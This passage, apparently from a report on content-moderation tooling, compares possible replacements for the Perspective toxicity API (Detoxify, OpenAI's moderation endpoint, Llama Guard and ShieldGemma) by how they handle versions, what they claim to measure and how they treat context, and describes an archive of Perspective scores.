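Once Perspective closes, developers will have to redo these checks with whatever replaces it. The main options differ in whether a developer can keep a fixed version, what they claim to measure, and how they treat context:

| Replacement | Version control | Stated construct | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Downloadable models, but names don't identify the version | Jigsaw's toxicity and related labels | Scores the text alone |
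| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Dated version available, but OpenAI controls access | 13 fixed categories of harm | Returns separate results for the user's input and the reply |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Downloadable models, but the policy needs its own version | A written policy | Can read the conversation with the policy |

Detoxify is the closest substitute, because it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Hanu and Thewlis report in *Detoxify* that it was updated for current software in October 2026, so the project is still active. In October 2021, they replaced the multilingual model but kept its name. The new model's AUC is 0.921, up from 0.897, and ranges from 0.892 for Italian to 0.972 for Turkish. Because the same name can refer to different versions, a developer should save the model file itself.

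Like Perspective, Detoxify can rate harmless frustration as toxic. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's developers report that it gave "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7%. They recommend further training on data that represents the intended use. That could help a support service, but the service's developer would need to save the new model and test it on conversations that weren't in its training data.

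OpenAI's service is free and covers more kinds of harm. Hartmann and colleagues criticise it for offering a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", behind which the model can change, but OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, also lists a version dated 26 September 2024. Choosing that version should prevent silent changes, but only for as long as OpenAI keeps it available. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced this model, which is based on GPT-4o, so Chen and colleagues' 2023 results for OpenAI describe an older system.

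OpenAI's *Moderation* guide defines categories such as harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm, but none for mistaken medical advice. The reply about tablets and wine could therefore pass, since it presents the combination as safe and doesn't encourage self-harm. OpenAI also warns that a refusal or another safe reply can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. A reward based on the scores would penalize safe replies flagged this way without anyone reviewing them.

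Guard models are the most adaptable option because the developer writes the policy and can include the user's message with the reply. Hartmann and colleagues object that people track changes to these policies no more carefully than they tracked changes to earlier models. They conclude that no available classifier has both a citable version and an adequate description of what it measures. A developer can come close to meeting both requirements for a single project by saving the model, policy and threshold together as one version. The guard models tested on therapy and crisis messages had very different error rates, so even a well-written policy needs testing on labelled replies.

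To help researchers compare replacements with Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected six scores for each text between May and August 2026. The archive contains record identifiers rather than the texts, which users have to retrieve from the original datasets. Because Perspective's version number isn't disclosed, each record has the date and time of scoring. A developer could run Detoxify on the same texts to find the threshold that best matches an old Perspective filter, though this would also preserve Perspective's errors.

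None of the 77 datasets appears to be a collection of counselling conversations. Developers who want Perspective's scores for their own support chats have to collect them before the service closes. Only those who already have access can do so, because Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February 2026.
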